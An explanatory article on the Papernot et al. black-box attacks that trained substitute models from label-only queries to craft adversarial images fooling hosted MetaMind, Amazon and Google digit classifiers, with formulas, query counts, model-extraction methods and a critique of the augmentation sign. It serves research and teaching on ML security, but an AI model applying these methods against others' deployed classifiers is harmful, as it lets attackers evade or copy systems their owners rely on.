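# Jacobian-based substitute training and the black-box attacks on image classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google

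## Hosted classifiers, adversarial examples and the papers of 2016–2017

Jacobian-based substitute training is a technique for fooling a machine-learning classifier that an attacker can query over the internet but cannot inspect. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*. They tried it first on a classifier hosted by MetaMind, a Californian start-up, and later on classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. The technique combines two older findings, that slightly altered images can make a classifier go badly wrong and that images altered to fool one classifier often fool another.

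### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Most of the experiments on hosted classifiers used MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels. In the formulas below, $x$ is the list of an image's 784 pixel values, read row by row, each between 0 (blank) and 1 (full ink).

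A neural network trained on MNIST turns those 784 numbers into ten, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The ten outputs are never negative and add up to one, so people treat them as class probabilities. For a clearly written 7, the network might give 0.99 to the class "7" and almost nothing to the other nine. The label is the class with the largest probability. Someone who sees only the label "7" cannot tell whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.35.

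The network computes its output from its input using parameters, often many thousands of numbers set during training. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is its derivative with respect to every parameter, and nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

An attacker uses the same calculus differently. The parameters stay fixed, and the attacker differentiates with respect to the pixels. The gradient of the loss is then a list of 784 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss would rise if one pixel became slightly brighter. The Jacobian is the fuller version of this. It is the matrix of derivatives of every class output with respect to every input component,

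$$J_F(x) = \left[\frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

where $F_j$ is the output for class $j$ and $x_i$ is pixel $i$. For an MNIST network it has 784 × 10 = 7,840 entries.

In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) used a tiny network to show why such derivatives are useful to an attacker. They trained it to round each of its two inputs to 0 or 1 and compute the logical AND of the results. At (1, 0.37), the network's output was 0.11, close to the correct 0. At (1, 0.43), where the correct answer is still 0, the output was 0.95. The derivative with respect to the second input is very large between these two points and nearly zero for most other inputs, so an attacker who can compute it knows where a small change to the input will change the answer and where it will have little effect.

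### Adversarial examples and why small changes add up

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it while a person still reads it correctly. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used a numerical optimiser to search for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. On MNIST, a classifier still got 51% of digits right when random noise had made them hardly readable, but adversarial distortions more than ten times smaller reduced the attacked model's accuracy to 0%.

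Why should a classifier that shrugs off heavy noise fail on a faint pattern? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with the simplest model available, a linear one. Suppose a classifier separates 3s from 7s with a single score, a weighted sum of the pixels, $w^\top x$. Suppose also that the attacker may change each pixel by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. The best the attacker can do to raise the score is to brighten every pixel that has a positive weight and darken every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full $\epsilon$. In symbols the change is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, and its effect on the score is

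$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon\, m\, n,$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $m$ the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel does not depend on $n$, but the effect on the score grows in proportion to it.

Suppose, for example, that the average weight is 0.05 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25. Changing one pixel then moves the score by about 0.0125, while changing all 784 moves it by 9.8. If the model converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic curve, raising the score from −5 to 4.8 raises the probability from 0.7% to 99.2%. Random noise has a much smaller effect because its changes mostly cancel. If the weights are equal in size and the pixel changes have random signs, the typical effect grows with the square root of $n$, which is 28 for MNIST, so the score moves by about 0.35.

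Goodfellow and colleagues found that the error rate of a logistic regression classifying MNIST 3s and 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% when the images were altered with $\epsilon = 0.25$. This change, a quarter of the full brightness range, seems large, but they defend it on the ground that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

A neural network has no single list of weights, but the gradient of its loss at a given image can stand in for one. That substitution gives the fast gradient sign method:

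$$x^* = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the parameters, $y$ the correct label and $x^*$ the adversarial example. The method changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. It needs one gradient computation per image, whereas the earlier optimiser needed a long search. At $\epsilon = 0.25$, it raised the error rate of a maxout network, which is built from piecewise linear units, to 89.4% on MNIST. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%.

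The argument is exact for linear models but only approximate for deep networks, and later work has shown the approximation to be rougher than Goodfellow and colleagues supposed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced trained networks along straight lines through the input space and counted how often their behaviour switched from one linear piece to another. An image and its adversarial counterpart did not lie on the same piece, and the fast-gradient direction crossed more boundaries than a random direction did. Linearity near an image therefore cannot fully explain why the method works on deep networks.

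A second way of making adversarial examples, the saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues, changes an image two pixels at a time. At each step, it uses the Jacobian to pick the pair whose change most raises the probability of a chosen wrong class while lowering that of the others. On MNIST, it reached the chosen class in 97.10% of attempts and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

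Both attacks begin by computing the model's derivatives, which requires its parameters. A company that rents out a classifier does not normally share these parameters.

### Three services that trained classifiers for their customers

By early 2016, a customer with labelled data but no expertise could have another company build and host a classifier. MetaMind sold tools for language processing, computer vision and predictions from databases, according to Darrow (2016) in *Salesforce Has Big Plans For Latest Artificial Intelligence Acquisition*. Anyone with a MetaMind API key could upload a dataset, start automatic training and send new inputs for classification. Papernot and colleagues registered for a key and uploaded 50,000 MNIST images. Thirty-six hours later they had a classifier and a figure for its accuracy. MetaMind did not disclose the classifier's architecture, parameters or training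 algorithm, and the API returned a class label for each input.

The researchers followed much the same procedure with Amazon Machine Learning and Google's Cloud Prediction API. For Amazon, they uploaded the images to the company's online storage as a table, chose the multiclass option and left every other setting at its default. Training took a few minutes. Amazon's interface also returned probabilities, which they discarded to match the weaker access they assumed. Google let them specify only that the problem had several classes. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was a multinomial logistic regression, the multiclass version of the linear model above, but the researchers could not find out what kind of model Google used.

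In all three cases, the researchers were both the customer and the attacker. They had supplied the classifier's training data, though the attack made no use of their knowledge of it. They did not know what kind of model the company had trained, so they called the MetaMind trial the first correctly blinded experiment on adversarial examples as a security risk.

Salesforce bought MetaMind in April 2016 (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Salesforce Acquires A.I. Startup MetaMind*). VentureBeat quoted MetaMind's co-founder Richard Socher as saying that its products would end on 4 May for free users and on 4 June for monthly subscribers, while Salesforce folded the technology into its own services. Outsiders therefore had about four months after the first version of the paper appeared to repeat the experiment on the original system.

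### What earlier attackers needed

The idea of attacking one model through another predates 2016. Szegedy and colleagues had already noticed that adversarial examples transfer, although the transfer rate, the share of examples crafted on one model that another misclassifies, was often low in their experiments. To test how much transfer depended on shared training data, they split the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000 and trained networks on each half. Examples crafted on a network trained on the first half fooled a network of the same design trained on the second half 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. When they increased the average distortion from about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused an error rate of only 2.7%.

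Given that jump, the high transfer rates in later results with larger distortions do not contradict the low rates of 2013. By the same measure of distortion, a fast-gradient-sign change with $\epsilon = 0.25$ has a size of 0.25, ignoring any clipping of pixels to the permitted range. That is two and a half times the size of the enlarged distortions and about four times that of the minimal ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues added evidence that different models tend to make the same mistake. On images that fooled their maxout network, a much simpler softmax classifier (logistic regression extended to ten classes) chose the same wrong digit 54.6% of the time.

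Security researchers had meanwhile been training stand-in models deliberately. Battista Biggio and colleagues set out the approach in 2013 in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (posted as a preprint in 2017). They distinguish an attacker with perfect knowledge, who has the trained model, from one with limited knowledge, who must train a surrogate on other data and attack that. They add that the second attacker should label the surrogate's training data with the target classifier's answers wherever those are available. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), studied support vector machines, which were common classifiers before deep learning became dominant. Its experiments again showed that an attacker without precise knowledge of the classifier could reliably evade it by using a surrogate.

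Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov used a substitute model to attack a detector of malicious PDF files in 2014. Papernot and colleagues object that this attack needed labelled data, which is expensive to collect, and knowledge of the detector's hand-designed features, and that it was evaluated only on random forests and a support vector machine. They also discuss a malware attack by Weilin Xu and colleagues that generated evasive files with a genetic algorithm, without training a substitute. The attack relied on the probabilities that the detector returned, which a defender can hide, and took six days of heavy querying to produce 500 evasive files.

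Given this earlier work, the 2016 attack has a narrower claim to novelty than the phrase "black-box attack" suggests. Surrogates and transfer were already known, and published work had advised taking labels from the target. But an attacker still needed a large collection of realistic inputs. Papernot and colleagues removed that need by having the attacker start with about a hundred images and generate the remaining training inputs.

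### The papers

The first version of the work, from February 2016, covered two deep neural networks, the classifier at MetaMind and a traffic-sign classifier that the researchers had trained themselves. A companion paper on transferability followed in May 2016. It extended the method to older types of model, such as support vector machines and decision trees, and reduced the number of queries by augmenting only a random selection of the inputs in each round. It also reported the attacks on Amazon and Google.

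The version that people usually cite, *Practical black-box attacks against machine learning*, covers all three hosted classifiers. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) presented it in April at ASIA CCS, a computer-security conference of the Association for Computing Machinery. The title now said "machine learning" instead of "deep learning systems", which reflects the wider range of targets. The attack became known by the figures in the abstract: MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%.

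The target, or oracle, is the hosted classifier under attack, and the substitute is the attacker's local stand-in for it. The attacker has the target label a small set of realistic inputs and trains a crude substitute on those labels. Over several rounds, the attacker uses the substitute's Jacobian to make new inputs, has the target label them, and retrains the substitute on the enlarged set. The attacker then applies the fast gradient sign method to the substitute, whose parameters the attacker knows, and submits the resulting images to the target.

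## Label-only access and what the attacker is assumed to know

For an image $x$ of a digit, the target computes ten probabilities, $O_0(x)$ to $O_9(x)$. Papernot and colleagues assume that the attacker sees only

$$\tilde{O}(x) = \arg\max_{j} O_j(x),$$

which is the index of the largest one. The attacker may submit any image and gets one index back for each. The probabilities, the parameters, the architecture and the training data all stay hidden.

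The attacker then takes an ordinary image and looks for a small change $\delta$ such that

$$\tilde{O}(x + \delta) \neq \tilde{O}(x).$$

The attacker only needs the target to give a wrong label, which is easier than making it label a 3 as an 8 specifically. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and warned that success rates in the easier setting can be too high to indicate much about the harder one.

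The researchers formally define an adversarial example using the smallest change that makes the target misclassify an image, but they do not search for that change in their experiments. Instead, they fix $\epsilon$ in advance, apply the fast gradient sign method and count the target's mistakes. They advise against an $\epsilon$ above 0.4, since larger changes are easier for people to notice and hardly raise the transfer rate.

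The condition also compares the target's label with its earlier label, which may have been wrong. Amazon's model classified 92.17% of the MNIST test images correctly. The published transfer rate counts errors over all 10,000 altered test images, so up to about 780 of those errors would have occurred without the attack.

### What probabilities would give away

An attacker who has the target's parameters can differentiate the target directly and doesn't need a substitute. An attacker who has the training data, or plenty of similar data, can train a similar model without querying the target.

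An attacker who sees the target's class probabilities can estimate its whole Jacobian at a given image. The attacker brightens one pixel very slightly, submits the image again, and divides the change in each probability by the change in the pixel. Doing this for every pixel of an MNIST image takes 785 queries, one for the original and one for each of the 784 pixels. This doesn't work with labels alone, because a tiny change to one pixel almost never changes the most probable class.

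For simple models, probabilities give away the parameters as well. A softmax regression on MNIST has a list of 784 weights $w_j$ and a constant $b_j$ for each digit, and computes

$$O_j(x) = \frac{e^{w_j^\top x + b_j}}{\sum_{k} e^{w_k^\top x + b_k}}.$$

Dividing $O_j$ by $O_0$ cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms removes the exponentials:

$$\log\frac{O_j(x)}{O_0(x)} = (w_j - w_0)^\top x + (b_j - b_0), \qquad j = 1, \dots, 9.$$

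The attacker can compute the left side from the target's answer. The right side is linear in 785 unknowns (784 differences between weights and one difference between constants). Each full answer therefore gives nine linear equations, one for each $j$, and 785 suitable answers fix all 9 × 785 = 7,065 unknowns. The attacker learns only these differences, not the weights themselves, but the differences are enough to compute the probabilities.

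Queries are suitable if each one adds an equation that the others don't already imply. Images made of random grey pixels would work, but ordinary digits wouldn't, because their corner pixels are always blank and so give no information about the corner weights. The attacker also needs the probabilities to enough decimal places.

A label gives much less. If the target answers $j$, the attacker learns only that

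$$(w_j - w_k)^\top x + (b_j - b_k) \geq 0$$

for each of the nine other classes $k$. These are inequalities, and many different models satisfy any finite number of them. Doubling every weight and constant, for example, changes the probabilities but leaves every label as it was.

An attacker can get an approximate equation from labels by finding a point where two classes tie. The attacker takes two images with different labels, queries the image halfway between them, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Ten halvings locate the change to within about a thousandth of the original distance. This takes ten queries to get one approximate equation, whereas a single query that returns probabilities gives nine exact ones.

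Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, measured the difference on small public data sets, most of them with far fewer inputs than MNIST. They wanted a near-perfect copy of each target. With probabilities, they solved for the parameters. With labels alone, they retrained a model of the same type on the target's answers, and for the two regressions they got the best results by choosing queries near the current copy's decision boundary. These are the average numbers of queries they needed:

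| Type of target | With probabilities | With labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 (full agreement) | 827 (over 99% agreement) |
| Softmax regression | 260 (full agreement) | 26,000 (over 99.9%) |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 (over 99.9%) | 108,200 (99.16%) |

Extracting a model from labels alone therefore takes between 20 and 100 times as many queries as extracting it from confidence scores, and the copy is slightly worse. For softmax regression, the label-only attack used 100 queries per parameter. An MNIST-sized model has 7,850 parameters, so at that rate it would take 785,000 labels, compared with 800 for the substitute that fooled Amazon's model.

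Much of this gap comes from the two attacks' different aims. Tramèr and colleagues point out that Papernot's group accepted a substitute that agreed with the target about 80% of the time, which was enough for adversarial examples to transfer. Papernot and colleagues also make the comparison, but they wrongly write that the other attack needed 108,200 labels to recover a network with 2,225 parameters. That figure is an average over several networks. At 100 labels per parameter, the network they mention would have taken 222,500 labels.

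### Who returned probabilities in 2016

MetaMind's interface returned only labels, as the threat model assumed. Amazon's also returned probabilities, which the researchers discarded to match the model. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) say in *Transferability in Machine Learning* that they did this to keep their assumptions about the attacker realistic, and the 2017 paper adds that real attackers have access to labels more often than to probabilities.

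In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues found that four of the five hosted services they reviewed (Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML) returned precise confidence values with their labels. Amazon gave its values to 16 significant digits. Only PredictionIO did not return such values. Label-only access is easier to find in finished products. Suya and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that answers "match" or "no match".

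Discarding the probabilities made the result more general, since an attack that needs only labels also works when a service returns probabilities. But an attacker could have done more to an Amazon model at the time than the experiment shows. Tramèr and colleagues trained one on a small set of 64-pixel digit images and used the probabilities to copy it with 650 queries. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested, and the attack took 70 seconds and cost seven cents.

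Tramèr and colleagues had switched off Amazon's default binning for that trial. This setting sorts each numerical input into bins and gives the regression the bin instead of the number. Papernot's group kept the default settings, so their Amazon target was probably a softmax regression on binned pixels. The count of 785 answers would not apply to it directly, because an attacker would first have to find the edges of the bins. Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker could do this by varying one input at a time and watching for jumps in the output.

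A service might round the probabilities it returns to make its model harder to copy, but rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the copying of softmax models. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, though it still did far better than an attack with labels alone.

### What the attacker starts with

"Black-box" may suggest that the attacker knows nothing, but the method takes several things for granted:

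- The attacker knows the task, for example that the target reads handwritten digits.
- The attacker knows the input format and can set each pixel exactly. Nobody has to print the image and photograph it.
- The attacker knows the set of classes, and so how many outputs the substitute needs.
- The attacker can pick a suitable type of model. Papernot and colleagues argue that this follows from the task, since convolutional networks are a standard choice for images.
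- The attacker has a seed set, the small collection of realistic inputs from which substitute training starts.

The seed set is the most demanding of these. It had 100 or 150 images in the attacks on digit classifiers and 500 or 1,000 in the attacks on the traffic-sign classifier. The attacker does not have to label the images, because the target does, but the images must look like real inputs. Substitutes failed to learn when the queries were chosen with random noise.

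An attacker who wants to fool a digit classifier can easily collect a hundred digits, but medical scans or a bank's transaction records would be harder to get. Suya and colleagues sort attacks by how much data the attacker has and how closely it resembles the target's training data. They place attacks that train a surrogate on synthetic inputs in the category where the attacker has a small amount of data from the same distribution as the target's. They think a real attacker is more likely to have a large amount of data that only loosely resembles the target's, and they found almost no published attacks designed for that case.

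The researchers also used some knowledge that the threat model leaves out. They developed two refinements of the algorithm on their own targets, trained on 50,000 labelled MNIST images, and then used these refinements against Amazon's and Google's classifiers. An attacker with a hundred unlabelled digits could not have tuned them this way, although anyone can now read the settings in the papers.

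### How blind the experiments were

In a blinded medical trial, the people running it don't know things that might influence the result. Papernot and colleagues say their experiments were blinded because they could access each hosted classifier only after its training had finished. The companion paper makes the same claim for Google.

The claim addresses a weakness in earlier work. When the same people train both the target model and the model used to attack it, they may unintentionally choose similar architectures, settings or preprocessing, which makes the transfer rate look better than it should. The researchers could not have matched the designs of MetaMind's and Google's models because they had no way of seeing them. The case is a little weaker for Amazon because its public documentation named the type of model, though the researchers say they found this documentation while analysing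 their results.

The researchers could not see inside the target models, but they had supplied the training data themselves, so they knew the image format, the ten classes and how the digits had been scaled and centred. In most of the attacks, the seed images came from the MNIST test set, which was not used to train the targets but closely resembles the training set. Someone attacking a stranger's classifier would have to guess these details. That classifier might have been trained on photographs of envelopes, or have a class for "not a digit".

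For a second attack on MetaMind, one of the researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, ten for each class, and converted them to the MNIST format. The substitute trained from these seeds classified digits less accurately than the first, but its adversarial examples still fooled the target most of the time. This is good evidence that the seeds need not come from the data set used to train the target.

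The trackpad test answers only part of the objection. The person with the trackpad still knew the format and the classes, and the attack altered MNIST test images. The papers report this test only for MetaMind. The attacks on Amazon and Google started from 100 MNIST test images, and those on the traffic-sign classifier started from the test set of its own dataset.

The researchers had good reason to attack only models made for their own accounts, since this harmed nobody. They also told all three companies what they had found. Tramèr and colleagues likewise attacked only models in their own accounts. An experiment on a stranger's classifier would have been more convincing, but it would have needed the stranger's consent, and asking for it could have put the stranger on guard.

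### What later researchers kept and what practitioners doubt

Label-only access became a standard setting for research. Suya and colleagues list dozens of attacks that assume it, which they call "hard-label" attacks. Most of these use neither a substitute nor a seed set. They usually start from an image that already gets the label the attacker wants and move it step by step towards the original image, querying the target to check that the label stays the same. Such an attack needs no training data, but it must query the target for each new image, whereas a trained substitute can produce any number of adversarial examples without further queries.

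The survey also shows that attackers do much worse when they see only labels. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that saw every probability almost always succeeded. Suya and colleagues consider an intermediate setting most likely for a commercial service, in which the target returns scores for only its few most probable classes. They found only one published attack designed for this setting. When they adapted a stronger attack to use the top score, it mostly did worse than a method that used only the label.

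People who study deployed systems also question whether anyone attacks classifiers like this at all. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) found it unclear how the usual academic threat model applied to vision models in actual use. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and academia made the point more sharply in a 2023 conference paper, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's group could not identify a single attacker who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack.

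Two recent papers on security software take the criticism seriously. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to attack a malware detector but acknowledges that a real adversary might try many random changes and keep the best. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) goes further, arguing that attackers cannot see the gradients of a model that monitors network traffic for intruders, that outsiders are not meant to query the system, and that the features of network traffic constrain one another too tightly to be altered freely.

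The lack of access to the target's gradients does not count against Papernot's attack, because the attacker uses the substitute's gradients instead. The constraints on network traffic have no close equivalent in images, where an attacker can change each pixel separately. The absence of known cases is harder to interpret. Easier methods may be enough, or victims may seldom learn how an attacker fooled their classifier, but neither explanation would mean that the attack fails.

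The objection about queries is the serious one, and its strength depends on the product. A stranger cannot easily send 800 chosen inputs to a company's internal intrusion detector, but could send them to some hosted classifiers. In 2016, Google and BigML let customers sell access to models they had trained. Google's minimum price was 50 cents per 1,000 queries, so 800 labels would have cost 40 cents at that price.

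## Growing the substitute's training set along its own gradients

The attacker starts with about a hundred unlabelled images, which are too few to train a useful substitute. The target will label any image it is sent, so the attacker generates more images and has the target label them. Most of the method's design is about choosing which images to generate.

In principle, the attacker could submit every possible image and get a perfect copy of the target. If each of $M$ pixels can take $K$ values, there are $K^M$ possible images. For MNIST, with 784 pixels and 256 grey levels, that is about $10^{1888}$. Even if every pixel were either blank or full ink, there would be about $10^{236}$. Papernot and colleagues call this approach intractable and add that a very large number of queries would make the attacker easy to detect.

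They also tried using Gaussian noise as queries, but the substitutes could not learn from the target's answers. They think this is because noise looks nothing like the images a digit classifier usually receives. The target must label even grey static as one of ten digits, but that label gives little information about how it separates a 3 from an 8.

Adding noise to real digits would have a different weakness. Random changes to the pixels mostly cancel out, so the classifier would label nearly all slightly noisy copies of a 7 as "7", and the attacker would have used queries on labels that were easy to predict.

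The attacker needs the target's derivatives to choose better directions, but label-only access doesn't provide them. Papernot and colleagues use the substitute's derivatives instead, even while the substitute is still a poor approximation of the target.

### The algorithm

The procedure has five steps, and the attacker repeats the last three.

1. **Collect seeds.** The attacker gathers the seed set, $S_0$. For a digit classifier, this could be ten images of each digit.
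2. **Choose an architecture.** The attacker picks a type of model that suits the task. The choice has a fairly limited effect on the attack's success, and an attacker can also train several substitutes and keep the best.
3. **Label.** The attacker sends the images to the target and records the label it returns for each.
4. **Train.** The attacker trains the substitute on the labelled images by ordinary methods.
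5. **Augment.** The attacker makes one new image from each image in the set, using the substitute's derivatives, and adds the new images to the set.

The augmentation step is the new part. If $S_\rho$ is the set of images in round $\rho$, the next set is

$$S_{\rho+1} = \Big\{\, x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{\tilde O(x)}(x)\big) \;:\; x \in S_\rho \Big\} \,\cup\, S_\rho .$$

Here $\tilde O(x)$ is the target's label for $x$, and $F_{\tilde O(x)}$ is the substitute's output for that label. If the target labeled an image a 7, the attacker computes how the substitute's output for "7" would change as each pixel became brighter. These derivatives form one row of the substitute's Jacobian, which has a row for each class. The attacker uses only their signs, brightening each pixel with a positive derivative by $\lambda$ and darkening each pixel with a negative one by $\lambda$. In most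 of the experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.1, a tenth of the brightness range.

The attacker generates the new images on their own computer and queries the target only to label them. In each round, the attacker keeps the old images and adds one new image for each, so the set doubles.

The papers call each round a "substitute epoch", which is easy to confuse with an ordinary training epoch, a single pass through the training data. In each round of the MetaMind attack, the researchers trained the network from scratch for ten ordinary epochs, using a set of labelled images that grew from round to round.

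Retraining also affects which images the attacker gets. Each round applies the formula to the whole set, so every seed is a starting point again. If the signs of the derivatives never changed, a seed's second new image would be identical to its first, and after $\rho$ rounds each seed would have $2^\rho$ images in the set but only $\rho + 1$ different ones. Any further variety comes from the signs changing as the substitute is retrained and as the images move. Neither paper reports how often the signs change, so the set may contain fewer distinct images than its size suggests.

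### Which way the step goes

Papernot and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that the substitute needs more examples in the directions along which its output varies. Their second reason is that the technique is meant to approximate the target's decision boundaries, where its label changes, with few queries, rather than to maximize the substitute's accuracy.

The formula fits the second aim awkwardly, as an example with two pixels shows. Let the pixels be $a$ and $b$, and let there be two classes, A and B. The substitute's score for A is

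$$s(a, b) = 2a - b,$$

and the substitute answers A when the score is positive and B when it is negative. Its decision boundary is the line where the score is zero. The attacker has the image (0.5, 0.5), whose score is 0.5, and the target has labelled it A.

The derivatives of the score are 2 with respect to $a$ and −1 with respect to $b$, so their signs are + and −. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the published rule brightens $a$ and darkens $b$. The new image is (0.6, 0.4), and its score is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, which is deeper inside class A than the original. If the attacker had subtracted the step instead, the new image would have been (0.4, 0.6), with a score of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is nearer the boundary than the original.

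Suppose the target labels an input A whenever $1.4a$ is greater than $b$. It labels (0.6, 0.4) as A, since 0.84 is greater than 0.4. The substitute already predicted A, so the attacker learns very little from this query. The target labels (0.4, 0.6) as B, since 0.56 is less than 0.6, but the substitute still predicts A. Training on that label would help to correct the substitute's boundary.

The same point holds for any network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the output for the correct class. If $y$ is the label the target gave, then

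$$\nabla_x L = -\frac{\nabla_x F_y(x)}{F_y(x)} \quad\text{and so}\quad \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L) = -\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_y(x)\big),$$

because $F_y(x)$ is always positive. The published augmentation step is therefore the fast gradient sign method run backwards. It makes an image that the substitute finds easier to classify. With a minus sign, the step would be a mild adversarial attack with $\epsilon = 0.1$, and the attacker would be asking the target about the kind of image that the finished substitute will later produce.

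The published rule moves an image away from the substitute's boundary when the substitute and the target agree on its label, but towards the boundary when they disagree. Suppose the target had labelled (0.5, 0.5) as B, while the substitute still classified it as A. The rule uses the target's label, so it would raise the score for B, which is $b - 2a$. The positive step would lead to (0.4, 0.6), towards the substitute's misplaced boundary. Early substitutes may disagree with the target fairly often, but the attacker trains each substitute on the images before augmenting them, which reduces the disagreement.

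The companion paper on transferability contains a further reason to doubt that the plus sign suits the stated aim. Its separate augmentation rule for support vector machine substitutes has a minus sign. Papernot and colleagues explain that this rule moves an image in the same direction as their adversarial attack on such machines, but usually by less, so that the new image lands near the boundary instead of beyond it. They don't explain why the rule for neural networks and logistic regressions has a plus sign.

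### Alternating the sign

The companion paper introduced a refinement, which the 2017 paper also describes. After every $\tau$ rounds, the attacker reverses the direction of the step:

$$\lambda_\rho = \lambda \cdot (-1)^{\lfloor \rho/\tau \rfloor},$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With $\tau = 3$, the attacker adds the step in rounds 0, 1 and 2, subtracts it in rounds 3, 4 and 5, and adds it again in rounds 6, 7 and 8. The researchers recommend setting $\tau$ to the number of rounds after which augmentation stops improving the substitute much.

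When the target and substitute were both neural networks, the change raised the share of test images that both labeled the same way from 78.01% to 89.28%.

Papernot and colleagues suggest that clipping may be the reason. After a few rounds of steps in one direction, some pixels would be darker than blank or brighter than full ink, so the attacker has to clip them to the nearest permitted value. In the two-pixel example, five positive steps take (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). A sixth would give (1.1, −0.1), which clips back to (1, 0), so the attacker would query the same image twice. On MNIST, clipping would begin even sooner than the researchers suggest, because most pixels in a digit are blank from the start, and a step that darkens a blank pixel has no effect after clipping.

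The example suggests another explanation, that the negative rounds move images towards the boundary, where labels are more informative. Two negative steps from (0.5, 0.5) lead first to (0.4, 0.6), with a score of 0.2, and then to (0.3, 0.7), with a score of −0.1. The attacker then has labels on both sides of the substitute's boundary.

This explanation can't be complete, though, because most of the queries in the experiment came from positive rounds. Nine rounds expand the set from 100 seeds to 51,200 images, and the last three rounds, all positive, produce 44,800 of them. The negative rounds could still have mattered by moving the starting points, since they produced 5,600 of the 6,400 images from which the last three rounds began.

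Alternation also keeps the images closer to real digits. If the signs of the derivatives stayed the same, nine positive steps would change a pixel by up to 0.9, almost the full range, while with $\tau = 3$ no pixel would move more than 0.6 from its original value. The Korean paper *감쇠 요소가 적용된 데이터 어그멘테이션을 이용한 대체 모델 학습과 적대적 데이터 생성 방법*, whose title refers to augmentation with a decay factor, treats distortion as the main fault of the original method. It argues that the images become more distorted as augmentation continues and that a substitute trained on them overfits, fitting these odd images at the expense of ordinary ones. Papernot and colleagues had tried shrinking the step over time and saw no substantial improvement, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from reduced distortion.

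A run with a negative step in every round would help to separate these explanations. It should do at least as well as alternation if closeness to the boundary is the cause, and as poorly as the all-positive version if the cause is clipping or distortion. The published comparison covers only a constant positive step and an alternating one.

The step size $\lambda$ affected the transfer of adversarial examples more than the substitute's accuracy on ordinary digits. Papernot and colleagues report that changing $\lambda$ from 0.1 altered accuracy by no more than 3%, although larger steps made training less stable and smaller ones slowed it down. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the transfer rate from 22.35% to 10.82% for small perturbations ($\epsilon = 0.25$), but only from 85.22% to 82.07% at $\epsilon = 0.5$.

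### The sign in the published code

Goodfellow and Papernot also started CleverHans, a software library of attacks and defences that includes a tutorial on this attack. An early version of the library's *mnist_blackbox.py* sets $\lambda$ to 0.1 and passes that value to the augmentation function in every round, so it follows the original formula without alternating the sign of $\lambda$.

The tutorial trains the substitute six times but augments the set only five times, because images made after the last training would go unused. The algorithm as printed includes that extra augmentation. The set grows from 150 seed images to 4,800, and the target, a convolutional network trained on the same computer, labels the 4,650 added images. The seeds keep their MNIST labels, a small departure from the paper, in which the target labels the seeds too.

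Luyu Wang and Gavin Ding of Borealis AI, a research laboratory, later rewrote the attack for PyTorch, another programming framework, in *Adversarial Box*. Their augmentation line also adds the step, and one of them marked it with the comment "???". The comment includes no explanation, but it is on the line where the sign question arises.

Their version doesn't clip the new images. After five positive steps, a pixel that began at full ink can have a brightness of 1.5. A network running on the attacker's own computer will accept such an image, but a hosted service might reject or clip it. Anyone testing the clipping explanation with this code would need to add clipping first.

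### Counting queries and limiting them

Doubling the set in every round soon becomes expensive. The attacker begins with $n$ seeds and has $2n$ images after one augmentation, $4n$ after two and $n \cdot 2^\rho$ after $\rho$. If the attacker keeps the labels from earlier rounds, each image needs only one query, so the total number of queries is also

$$Q = n \cdot 2^{\rho}.$$

With 100 seeds and ten augmentations, this comes to 102,400 queries, more than twice the 50,000 images the researchers used to train their targets. Needing that many queries defeats much of the purpose of the attack.

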